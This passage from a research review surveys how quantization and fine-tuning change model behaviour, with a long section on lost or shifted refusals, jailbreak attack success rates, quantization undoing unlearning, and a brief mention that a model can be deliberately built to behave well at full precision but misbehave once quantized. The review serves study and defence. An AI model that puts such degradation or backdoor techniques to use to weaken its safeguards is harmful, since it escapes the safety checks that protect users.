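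In these cases, the first token of the right answer usually still ranked near the top, with a median rank of 3.5 among more than 150,000 possible tokens. On a subset of the questions, the accuracy of the most probable written answer fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. But when the model wrote ten varied answers to each question, the share of questions with at least one right answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

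The grading may exaggerate the loss. The original model gave the date of the Azores' discovery as "Around 1427", and the pruned copy gave "the 15th century". The second answer was marked wrong, although it is vaguer than the first rather than inconsistent with it. Including one worked example in the prompt reduced the gap between original and copy from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example may have helped partly by showing what kind of answer was expected.

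### Losses in languages other than English

The pruning that Wen and colleagues applied cost 1.1 points of accuracy on written answers in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Quantization also affects languages unequally. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, gave small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models the same exam questions in eight languages, before and after 4-bit quantization in the NF4 format. Each question had ten options, so guessing earns 10%. These are the results for the larger model of each family:

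| Language | Gemma 4 E4B, original | Gemma 4 E4B, 4-bit | Qwen 3.5 4B, original | Qwen 3.5 4B, 4-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 65.5% | 61.2% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| Chinese | 54.4% | 50.3% | 61.9% | 58.3% |
| Russian | 58.5% | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.8% |
| Japanese | 59.0% | 53.2% | 59.0% | 55.1% |
| Arabic | 48.6% | 37.2% | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Hindi | 56.8% | 52.9% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Swahili | 49.2% | 42.0% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
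| Yoruba | 23.0% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 2.4% |

An English test of the Qwen model would have shown no loss, although the quantized copy lost about a third of its margin above the guessing level in Swahili. Script alone does not predict the damage. Gemma lost 11.4 points in Arabic while Qwen lost 2.7, and Gemma lost less in Hindi than in English. Soualhi describes Qwen's Hindi and Yoruba scores as a collapse, but the original model was already below the guessing level in both languages because it often failed to name a valid option. We can therefore learn almost nothing about quantization from those two results.

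Larger models show a similar but smaller difference. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) reports that quantizing a model with 103 billion weights lowered its automatic test scores by 0.7% in languages with Latin script and by 1.9% in others. When people rated answers to realistic prompts, some comparisons showed much larger losses, around 16%, so automatic tests may miss most of what users notice. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that quantization also tends to shift scores for bias and for responses to harmful instructions more in non-English languages than in English.

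One possible cause is that the sample text used by methods such as GPTQ and AWQ is often English. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) compared English samples with samples in other languages and mixtures. Non-English and mixed samples could lower perplexity by up to 3.52, and GPTQ was more sensitive to the choice of sample than AWQ. But sample text cannot be the whole explanation, because Soualhi also found unequal losses with NF4, which uses none.

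Some of the damage can be repaired. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) adds a small trained correction for each language to models quantized to 3 bits. These corrections reversed 70–83% of the increase in perplexity in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, but only 36–54% in French and Spanish, where perplexity had risen less. On average, a single correction shared by all the languages did about as well. The experiments measured recovery only by perplexity, which can look normal even when a model's answers have changed.

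### Long answers and long reasoning

Short tests understate how far a compressed copy can drift from the original in a long answer once one token has changed. Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this in models that read both images and text, in *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future*. With one quantization method, the divergence between original and copy was 2.8 times as large after their answers had split as it was on identical text. With another method, it was 3.9 times as large.

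Reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, give such differences more room to grow. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested five of them with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Storing only the weights in 4 bits largely preserved accuracy and length in the smallest model. Stronger compression made its answers both worse and longer on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

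| Version of the 1.5-billion-weight model | Accuracy | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16-bit original | 85.6% | 5,200 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit weights | 71.6% | 6,800 |
| FlatQuant, 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 66.4% | 8,000 |
| AWQ, 3-bit weights | 47.0% | 23,400 |

Larger models suffered less. A 14-billion-weight model lost 4.0% of accuracy on average with 3-bit AWQ.

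Quantizing a model's running memory of the text, rather than its weights, can have the same effect. *STEPQuant* (2026) describes a Kimi model whose memory was stored in 4 bits with a simple method. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the model wrote an average of 63,400 tokens, close to the limit of 65,536, and got almost none right.

Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the errors of the 1.5-billion-weight model, after checking GPT-5's labels against human ones. They call an error overthinking if the model reached the right answer along the way but did not give it as the final answer. The original model made 72 errors, 19 of them from overthinking. The 3-bit AWQ copy made 265, of which 139, or 52%, were from overthinking. Overthinking accounts for 120 of the 193 additional errors with AWQ, but only 20 of the 70 with 3-bit GPTQ.

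The two versions differed most where the original's next-token prediction was already uncertain. There, the AWQ copy often produced words like "wait", "but" and "alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. The mathematical tokens hardly changed.

Lotfi and colleagues tested whether these words cause the failures by lowering the scores of 50 such tokens while the model wrote. Reasoning became 12–23% shorter on average, and overthinking errors in the AWQ copy fell by up to 58%. Lowering the scores of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. The targeted change also raised accuracy on MATH-500 by up to 14.2%, but the 3-bit AWQ copy remained far less accurate than the original.

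## Experiments on refusal and safety in compressed language models

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and check the result with a refusal rate, the share of such requests that a model declines. Tests of knowledge or mathematics do not measure refusal, which may also be unusually sensitive to small changes in the weights. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. A model tends to continue as it began, whether with an apology or with agreement, so a change in those tokens can determine whether it declines or helps.

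### Fewer refusals at stable quality

Some developers first check the quality of a quantized model's ordinary answers, and skip or postpone the safety tests if quality has held up. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format. They covered six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights, in GGUF files at up to seven levels of precision and in eleven 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ builds. The most precise version of each model was its baseline, leaving 45 builds to compare.

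The main measure of quality was BERTScore, which rates how similar an answer is to a reference answer. The safety tests included plainly harmful requests and jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. Kadadekar called a build a "hidden-danger" case if its quality fell by at most 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds met this rule:

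| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
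| Qwen2.5-7B | 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A 2-bit build of Mistral-7B narrowly failed to meet the rule, as its quality fell 2.1 points and its refusals fell 11.4. Of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds, seven are among the nine cases that met the rule. Two others, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so an ordinary test would have caught them. No GGUF build with 4 or more bits met the rule.

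How far refusal rates fall depends on how one counts refusals. The figures in the table appear to come from a search for typical refusal phrases, and for one build this method and a language model acting as judge gave results 65 points apart. The largest change was 57 points by the judge's count, compared with 68 in the table. For 3-bit GGUF builds, the judge's largest change was 8.2 points, which would put the 3-bit Llama-3.2-1B below the ten-point threshold. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. Kadadekar reports that the relabelling did not change any case's category.

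Software is a second possible cause. The GGUF builds ran in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in two others. Programs can differ in how they format a prompt, which can affect both quality and refusal. Rounding does not easily explain a quality gain of more than 8 points, so the two largest falls in refusal may partly reflect the change of program. Running the same 16-bit model in all three programs would separate the effect of the software from that of rounding.

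Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the builds of each model. For all 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This is a good reason not to use quality as a substitute for a safety test, but it does not show that the true relation differs between models. If the signs were random, all six models would have the same sign in only one pair in 32 on average, so noise alone would usually produce mixed signs.

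### The refusal-template index

Models that lost refusals also tended to lose their standard wording. Their remaining refusals opened in more varied ways and ran longer. Kadadekar turned this into a score, the Refusal Template Stability Index. It combines the changes in four features of a build's refusals:

- the share that begin with the most common opening;
- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals;
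- the entropy of the openings, a measure of how evenly they are spread;
- the average length.

The size of each change is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the builds in the study. The index is a weighted sum of the four results, with more weight on features that correlate more strongly with the loss of refusals. Of the 45 builds, 23 scored below 0.10, which counts as low risk. The other 22 went to safety testing, and they included all nine hidden-danger cases and the near miss. The best single feature flagged nine of these ten.

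These results come from the same 45 builds that Kadadekar used to choose the features and the cutoff. In one check, Kadadekar left out each build in turn, recalculated the weights from the others and got the same outcome, but the features and the cutoff stayed fixed. The index has not been confirmed on outside data. Kadadekar looked for public collections of refusals from several compressed versions of one model and found no suitable ones.

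Sending every AWQ, GPTQ, 2-bit and 3-bit build to safety testing is a much simpler rule and does almost as well on these data. It selects 23 builds, including all ten cases, and leaves 22 untested, one fewer than the index does. Computing the index also requires the model's replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those can count the refusals directly.

Kadadekar also tried four measurements inside the models, but they were no better at identifying builds that had stopped refusing. One of them tracked the direction in the model's activations that other research has linked to refusal. In every quantized build tested, this direction remained almost the same as in the original (cosine similarity above 0.97), whether or not the build had stopped refusing.

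### Opposite shifts in two small models

Kaya measured changes in refusal with closer controls, in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The study fixed its main tests in advance, gave each original model and its copies the same prompts, and used an 8-bit copy as a null comparison. In the first of two settings, the model had to continue a compliant reply to one of 562 harmful requests, given the reply's first eight tokens. This makes refusal as easy as possible to lose. In the second, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the reply from the start.

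A language model labelled each reply by whether it did what the prompt asked. The table gives flips in this label and net shifts in the rate of compliance:

| Model | Flips, 8-bit, reply begun | Net shift, 8-bit, reply begun (points) | Flips, 4-bit, reply begun | Net shift, 4-bit, reply begun (points) | Net shift, 4-bit, jailbreak prompts (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 | −2.3 |
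| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Individual flips can be misleading. The 8-bit copies assigned almost the same probabilities to ordinary text as the originals, yet 3% to 10% of their labels flipped, with no significant net shift. In the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, 104 labels flipped when the start of the reply was supplied, 52 in each direction. Kaya also sampled replies at random, as many chat services do. Two runs of the original Qwen2.5-3B then disagreed on 15% of prompts, compared with 18% for the original and its 4-bit copy. For Llama-3.2-3B, both figures were 19%.

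Two of the 4-bit shifts are clearly larger than this background. Once a reply had begun to comply, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%, a rise of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.8). Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, a fall of 10.2 points (interval 6.2 to 14.0). Of the 67 labels that flipped, 54 went from complying to not complying and 13 went the other way.

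The size of the first shift is uncertain. The estimate from Kaya's own labels on a sample of the replies is 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4). Most replies hit the 128-token limit. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if the harmful content had already appeared, whereas Kaya counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. The shift seems to depend on a strongly compliant opening, since a generic one produced a smaller rise that was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

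The second shift does not mean that quantization made Llama-3.2-3B safer, because the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, compared with 9.5% before quantization), although this comparison was exploratory. It refused plain harmless requests about as often as before.

For Qwen3-4B, compliance rose by 10.0 points on a preliminary set of 200 jailbreak prompts. On the 400 new prompts, it rose by 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction.

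General damage to the model does not explain the pattern, because Llama-3.2-3B had the largest shift even though it lost the least of the three in its ability to predict the original model's replies to harmless prompts.

### Matched perturbations

A shift in a 4-bit copy might be the same one that any disturbance of that size would cause, or its direction might depend on the particular rounding errors. To tell these apart, Kaya added errors of the same overall size, but in other patterns, to the original weights.

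If W stands for the original weights and E for the rounding errors, the 4-bit copy has the weights W + E. The neuron used earlier to explain quantization shows what the other patterns do. Its weights are −0.80, 0.37, 0.12 and −0.04, and its inputs are 1, 1, 1 and 5:

| Pattern | Errors added to the four weights | Change in the neuron's sum |
|---|---|---:|
| Real rounding error, E | 0.00, +0.03, −0.02, +0.04 | +0.21 |
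| Mirrored, −E | 0.00, −0.03, +0.02, −0.04 | −0.21 |
| Shuffled | +0.04, 0.00, +0.03, −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Gaussian noise of equal size | +0.010, −0.045, +0.025, −0.012 | −0.07 |
| Half size, ½E | 0.00, +0.015, −0.010, +0.020 | +0.11 |
| Double size, 2E | 0.00, +0.06, −0.04, +0.08 | +0.42 |

The first four error patterns have the same size (the square root of the sum of squares) but very different effects. Mirroring the errors reverses the effect, scaling them scales it, and random errors can have an effect in either direction. A whole network is more complex than a single sum, but its scores should change in roughly the same way when the errors are small. If refusal depended only on the size of the errors, the mirrored and random errors would shift behaviour in the same direction as the real ones.

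Kaya built these versions for the two models that had shifted, each in the setting where the shift occurred. In the real models, the shuffling took place within groups of 64 weights. These are the net shifts in compliance:

| Pattern | Qwen2.5-3B, reply begun (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
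| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The results fit the second explanation. In both models, the mirrored error moved compliance in the opposite direction from the real error, the random versions changed it little on average, and the shift grew almost in proportion to the real error's size. Neither mirrored version differed significantly from the original, but both differed clearly from the real copy.

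The case is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's three shuffled versions fell by an average of 4.8 points, almost half of the real shift, so part of the effect may come from the error values themselves rather than their positions. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift does not reverse when the sign of the error is reversed. Six random versions also give only a rough idea of how large a shift could arise by chance.

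The random versions show that disturbances other than rounding can also change refusal. One Gaussian version made Llama 6.5 points more compliant, and one shuffled version made it 7.3 points less compliant. Any single disturbance of this size, including the rounding in a quantized build, may shift the compliance rate by several points.

The half-size version raised Llama's perplexity on the original's harmless replies by only about 0.5%, which a routine check would probably miss, but compliance still fell by 5.8 points.

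Other 4-bit formats have different rounding errors and had different effects. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by 4.8 points, about as much as plain rounding did. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF type, did not significantly change either model's compliance, although 12% to 16% of the labels still flipped. It uses about 5 bits per weight including the scales, but that does not explain the result for Qwen2.5-3B, because plain rounding with smaller groups uses the same number of bits and still raised compliance by 4.1 points. MXFP4 worsened the prediction of ordinary text the most in all three models. It left Qwen2.5-3B's compliance unchanged on prompts with a reply already begun, but lowered Llama's compliance on jailbreak prompts by 16.0 points.

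### Why the studies disagree

The clearest conflict concerns Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that the AWQ build refused 22.7 points less often than the baseline and the GPTQ build 20.9 points less often. In Kaya's study, the AWQ build complied 1.0 point more often (interval −3.0 to +4.8), and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often, which is the opposite direction from Kadadekar's GPTQ result.

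Several differences could contribute:

- **Prompts.** Kadadekar's tests included plainly harmful requests. Kaya tested these two builds only on jailbreak prompts, of which the original already answered 45%.
- **Builds.** The two studies made their builds with different software, so the rounding errors probably differed.
- **Judges.** Kadadekar's figures rest on refusal phrases, whereas Kaya's judge assessed whether the content did what the prompt asked. A reply can contain an apology and still comply, or fail to help without refusing.
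- **Baselines.** Kaya compared each build with the 16-bit original in the same program. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in different programs from the GGUF files.

Different rounding errors alone are unlikely to explain why the two studies differ. In Kaya's test of plain rounding and its controls, normal-sized errors produced shifts of at most about 10 points, half of Kadadekar's figures. The studies agree on Q4_K_M. According to Kadadekar's judge, refusal changed by at most 2.7 points in any Q4_K_M build, and Kaya found no significant shift in the two models tested.

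Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) compared 66 quantized variants and, as Kaya reports, found no method that was consistently the safest. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports that they also found that small models vary more between quantization methods than large ones do. Both results are consistent with shifts that depend on the individual build.

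*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses. It measures the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Under sampling settings that make harmful answers more likely, the rate for Llama-2-7B rose from 25.1% in the original to 42.4% in a 4-bit AWQ copy, an increase of 17.3 points. The paper contrasts the 42.4% with a rate of 0.3% for the original, but that figure comes from the model's normal settings, so the gap also includes the effect of changing the settings.

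Even that rise may not come from rounding. With 8-bit AWQ, the rate was 39.1%, almost as high as with 4 bits, although the rounding step at 8 bits is only a sixteenth as large. If shifts grow roughly in proportion to the error, as in Kaya's tests, the 8-bit copy should have stayed close to the original. The similar rates suggest that the rise comes from some difference in software or set-up between the original and both compressed copies.

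Three other methods in the same study also train the model on sample data. When the data were ten harmless conversations, attacks on the 4-bit copies succeeded between 16.9% and 42.3% of the time. When the data were ten examples chosen to weaken safety, attacks succeeded between 53% and 85% of the time. Because further training alone can weaken refusal, these results cannot separate the effect of rounding from that of the data. They do show that a developer should know what the sample data contain.

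### Other languages and social bias

As with exam questions, a safety test in English can miss losses in other languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* gave three models the same harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows the share of safe replies before and after 4-bit GPTQ:

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
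| Gemma-7B, original | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| Gemma-7B, GPTQ | 93.4% | 43.9% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GPTQ | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |

Qwen-2.5-7B is the clearest example of a change that testing only in English would miss. Its share of safe replies stayed the same in English but fell by about 7 percentage points in Korean and 9 in Arabic. Two 8-bit methods that set their scales while the model runs usually kept the share closer to the original model's, within about 4 points in every language.

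The evidence on social bias is weaker. The study concludes that quantization tends to make models less fair, but most of its measurements changed little, some for the better and some for the worse. Two tests measured whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. Excluding one combination that produced only nonsense, all but one of the changes on these tests were below 2 points, and the exception was an improvement. Most quantized versions of Qwen-2.5-7B scored better overall than the original.

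Different safety tests can also give conflicting results for the same compressed model. With GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, fell from 76.5% to 34.7%. But on a separate set of English requests that a model should decline, its rate of harmful replies rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. A model can apparently lose the ability to answer questions about safety and still decline harmful requests.

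### Quantizing the running memory

Software can also quantize only a model's running memory, the key–value cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested this on eleven models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Its main measure is the share of requests refused by the original model that the model complies with after its cache is quantized.

Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% with 3 bits and 91.8% with 2. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% with 4 bits, but the damage was detectable from perplexity, which had already risen more than a thousandfold at 6 bits. With 3 bits, Llama-3.1's perplexity rose to 31, yet the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

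The measure counts lost refusals but not gained ones, so it cannot distinguish a net shift from flips in both directions. But background flips were rare in at least one case, as Qwen-2.5-7B lost only 0.2% of its refusals with a simulated 8-bit cache. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, the same model lost 7.1% and 30.3% of its refusals with two 8-bit floating-point formats, so not every 8-bit format is safe.

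The study explains these differences by the way the cache shares a scale. Each stored entry has many channels, and a few of them have much larger values than the rest. If all channels share one step size, the large ones make it too coarse for the others, as one large weight does in a group. A model whose refusals depend on the small channels then loses them. The study tests for this by giving each channel its own scale in the layer where the damage is greatest and measuring

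reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with one scale).

The reduction was 77% for Mistral-7B, so finer scales are a promising remedy. When the reduction is small, finer scales will not help much, and the study recommends keeping the most sensitive layers at 16 bits instead. This procedure recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals and took about 35 minutes of computing time. Choosing the remedy needed only 20 prompts, but finding the sensitive layers needed at least 50.

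### Information that returns after quantization

Developers sometimes use a method called unlearning to train a finished model to forget particular information, such as private data. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that quantization can undo this. According to Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Zhang and colleagues found that quantization restored up to 83% of the forgotten information.

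Rounding could explain why quantization can undo unlearning. Suppose that unlearning moves a weight from 0.37 to 0.36, and that quantization uses steps of 0.10. Both values round to 0.40, so quantization erases the change. If most changes are this small, the quantized model will be close to a quantized copy of the model before unlearning. A test of the 16-bit model would then show that the information was gone, even though the quantized copy that users receive still contained it.

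Safety training also changes an existing model, so rounding could in principle erase some of it in the same way. Such erasure cannot explain every change, because the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B in Kaya's study complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original. Egashira and colleagues have also shown that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once quantized.

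### Repairs

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep or restore safe behaviour in a quantized model. Q-resafe, a method by Chen and colleagues, has the original model and its quantized copy answer the same prompts, then trains the copy to prefer the original's answers. It changes only the weights that matter most for safety. On a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B, it took 1.2 hours of graphics processor time and lowered the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8%, close to the original's 0.3%. The rate was 13.9% when Q-resafe could adjust only 20% of the weights instead of 60%.

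For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the training and kept the important weights at 16 bits. Under the sampling settings above, the rate fell from 42.4% to 25.0%, the same as in the original.

Critical weight protection, the repair in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, also keeps selected weights at 16 bits, choosing those that affect safety and fairness more than general ability. In the main tests these were 60% of the weights, so the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, and most of the memory saving is lost. Protecting only 20% lowers the average to 6.4 bits. With that setting, Llama-3.1-8B still gave fewer harmful replies in English than the original model, but its accuracy on SafetyBench fell by almost 3 points.

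The repaired copy can also differ more from the original than the damaged one did. In Korean, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 15.2% of harmful requests before quantization, 9.6% after plain AWQ and 66.1% with protected weights. In Arabic, the share rose from 31.9% in the original to 89.1% in the repaired copy. The increase may be welcome, but it is new behaviour rather than a return to the original. Only a test with harmless Korean and Arabic requests could show whether the model had become better at recognising harm or just refused more often.

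Wee and colleagues change the quantization itself. Many methods rescale or rotate the weights before rounding, and choose the transformation that keeps the copy's outputs closest to the original's. The contrastive alignment loss adds a second aim, to keep the outputs away from those of the model before its safety training. With D for KL divergence, the quantity to minimise is

L = D(safety-trained model, copy) − 0.75 × D(earlier model, copy).

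The first term covers the 500 most probable tokens, and the second covers the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most. When Wee and colleagues used the whole vocabulary instead and raised the factor from 0.75 to 1, perplexity rose from about 11 to 69,000.

Using this method, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1 on SafetyBench when its weights and activations were quantized to 4 bits, compared with 57.5 under the best earlier method and 62.6 for the original model. The gains over the best earlier method were 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. These gains are small, and Llama-3.1-8B's score varied between 58.1 and 60.1 depending on the factor in the formula. SafetyBench measures knowledge about safety, not refusal, but Wee and colleagues also report that Qwen2-7B resisted harmful requests better. The method needs the model from before safety training, which some developers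 do not release.

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair safety damage from fine-tuning. The method adjusts the rounding so that harmful and harmless requests again produce clearly different activations. After fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 44.2% of test requests. The repaired 8-bit copy did so for 8.7%, while its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 48.3% to 47.8%. The repair takes about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a model of this size. The tests covered models with up to 9 billion weights and do not show whether the method can reverse losses that quantization itself causes.

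## Experiments on networks adapted to a new domain

Most experiments on adapted networks fine-tune them on labelled examples, so the developer can measure accuracy on the target domain directly instead of relying on the adaptation bound and its joint error. This test can still miss changes in how the network handles other inputs, and in behaviour that the new task doesn't require, such as refusing harmful requests.

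### Gains on the target domain, losses elsewhere

A developer who adapts a pretrained image network to new labels usually replaces its last layer, the head. Linear probing trains only the head, while full fine-tuning trains all the weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten datasets. On test images like those used for training, full fine-tuning reached an average accuracy of 85% and linear probing 83%. On shifted images, such as sketches instead of photographs, full fine-tuning reached 59% and linear probing 66%.

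Suppose, for example, that the pretrained layers compute the feature x₁ + x₂, the head multiplies it by v, and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. In the training data, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing sets v to 2, which gives the right answer for every input. Full fine-tuning, starting from v = 1 and taking very small steps, raises v and the weight on x₁ together until both are 1.41 and their product is 2. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is zero throughout training and so never contributes to an error. The network now computes 2x₁ + 1.41x₂, which is correct on the training data but wrong wherever x₂ is not zero.

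Training the head first and then the whole network avoids most of this distortion, because little error is left to correct when the other weights start to change. In the experiments, this order beat plain full fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar images and 10 on shifted ones. Plain full fine-tuning did better than linear probing when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small.

These figures compare two ways of adapting a network. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) instead measured accuracy before and after adaptation. The researchers fine-tuned a network on one of eight ImageNet variants, which included drawings, corrupted photographs and unusual viewpoints, and tested it on the other seven. For a network pretrained on ImageNet with labels, average accuracy on the other seven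 changed by between −4.0 and +5.9 points, depending on the variant used for fine-tuning, with a mean of +1.3. Some of the gains may come from overlap, since several variants are altered copies of the same ImageNet photographs.

CLIP networks, which learn from images and their captions, did much worse. Before fine-tuning, one pretrained on two billion captioned images had the highest average accuracy on the eight variants, 61.5% compared with 42.7% for the ImageNet network. After fine-tuning on a small dataset, it was less accurate on the other variants than networks pretrained on far less data. Accuracy also collapsed in a network pretrained on 400 million captioned images, but not in one pretrained on 100 million. A developer therefore cannot assume that the network that is most robust before fine-tuning will be the most robust afterwards.

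A newer study looked for such losses in robots. Vision–language–action models take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Retain*, fine-tuned only the vision part of five such models, either on images from new camera positions or on noisy images. They then ran each model and its original through the same 10,030 simulated tasks, which covered seven kinds of change. These are the success rates after training on new camera positions:

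| Model | New camera positions, before | New camera positions, after | Average change on the other six (points) | Worst change on the other six (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.2% | 94.5% | +1.4 | −2.8 |
| π0.5 | 70.7% | 92.7% | −0.3 | −3.9 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 80.8% | 83.4% | −5.2 | −12.4 |
| NORA-1.5 | 6.0% | 34.7% | −10.1 | −17.8 |
| X-VLA | 19.6% | 89.0% | −4.6 | −10.7 |

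Training on noisy images had similar results. The average off-target change was negative in eight of the ten combinations of model and training data, and in six of them the 95% confidence interval was entirely below zero. Reworded instructions also caused more failures in nine of the ten, even though the language part was frozen. The frozen parts still receive the output of the changed vision part, whatever the test varies.

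X-VLA's overall success rate rose from 69.3% to 76.3%, so that score alone would have hidden its losses. Xu and colleagues conclude that general forgetting does not fully explain such losses, because even after they subtracted each model's loss on the unaltered tasks, every model tuned on camera positions still did worse on at least one kind of change. Forgetting does, however, account for most or all of the average loss in two models, X-VLA and NORA-1.5, which fell by 3.8 and 13.4 points on the unaltered tasks.

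Remedies did not transfer reliably between models. A penalty that kept the vision part's output close to the original's raised X-VLA's average off-target change from −4.6 to +1.2 points but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's from +1.4 to −23.1. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights was safer. Weighting the fine-tuned version at three quarters eliminated X-VLA's average off-target loss but reduced its gain on new camera positions from 69.4 to 59.8 points. Averaging weights also gave Hwang and colleagues their best results for the ImageNet network.

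Fine-tuning can also improve robustness when that is its purpose. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that all the fine-tuned networks for microscope images of tissue rose in an overall ranking across three benchmarks, and that eight of the ten most robust networks were fine-tuned. One network's internal representations grouped images by hospital before fine-tuning and by biological class afterwards.

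### Biases that survive adaptation

In the example with x₁ and x₂, fine-tuning did not change the weight on x₂ because the new data contained no x₂. Old biases can survive for the same reason. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that each training step for a linear classifier moves the weights by a multiple of an input, so a feature missing from every new input keeps its old weight.

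In one experiment on image networks, researchers added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained networks on the altered dataset, and then adapted them to other datasets without any squares. Adding the square to test images caused more errors in these networks than in networks pretrained on clean photographs.

The effect also appeared without planted squares. Ordinary ImageNet networks associate a yellow circle with tennis balls. After these networks were adapted to CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, a yellow circle laid over the test images still skewed their predictions. The circle did not affect networks trained only on CIFAR-10. The standard CIFAR-10 test would not reveal this bias, because its images don't contain the circle.

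Whether fine-tuning on new data can remove a known bias depends on which weights are trained. When Salman and colleagues spread the yellow square evenly across the classes in the new data, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but training only the head did not. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct an inherited bias, often with negligible loss in performance. So although freezing most of the network can preserve its robustness, as Kumar and colleagues found, it also preserves its biases.

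### Harmless training data and refusal

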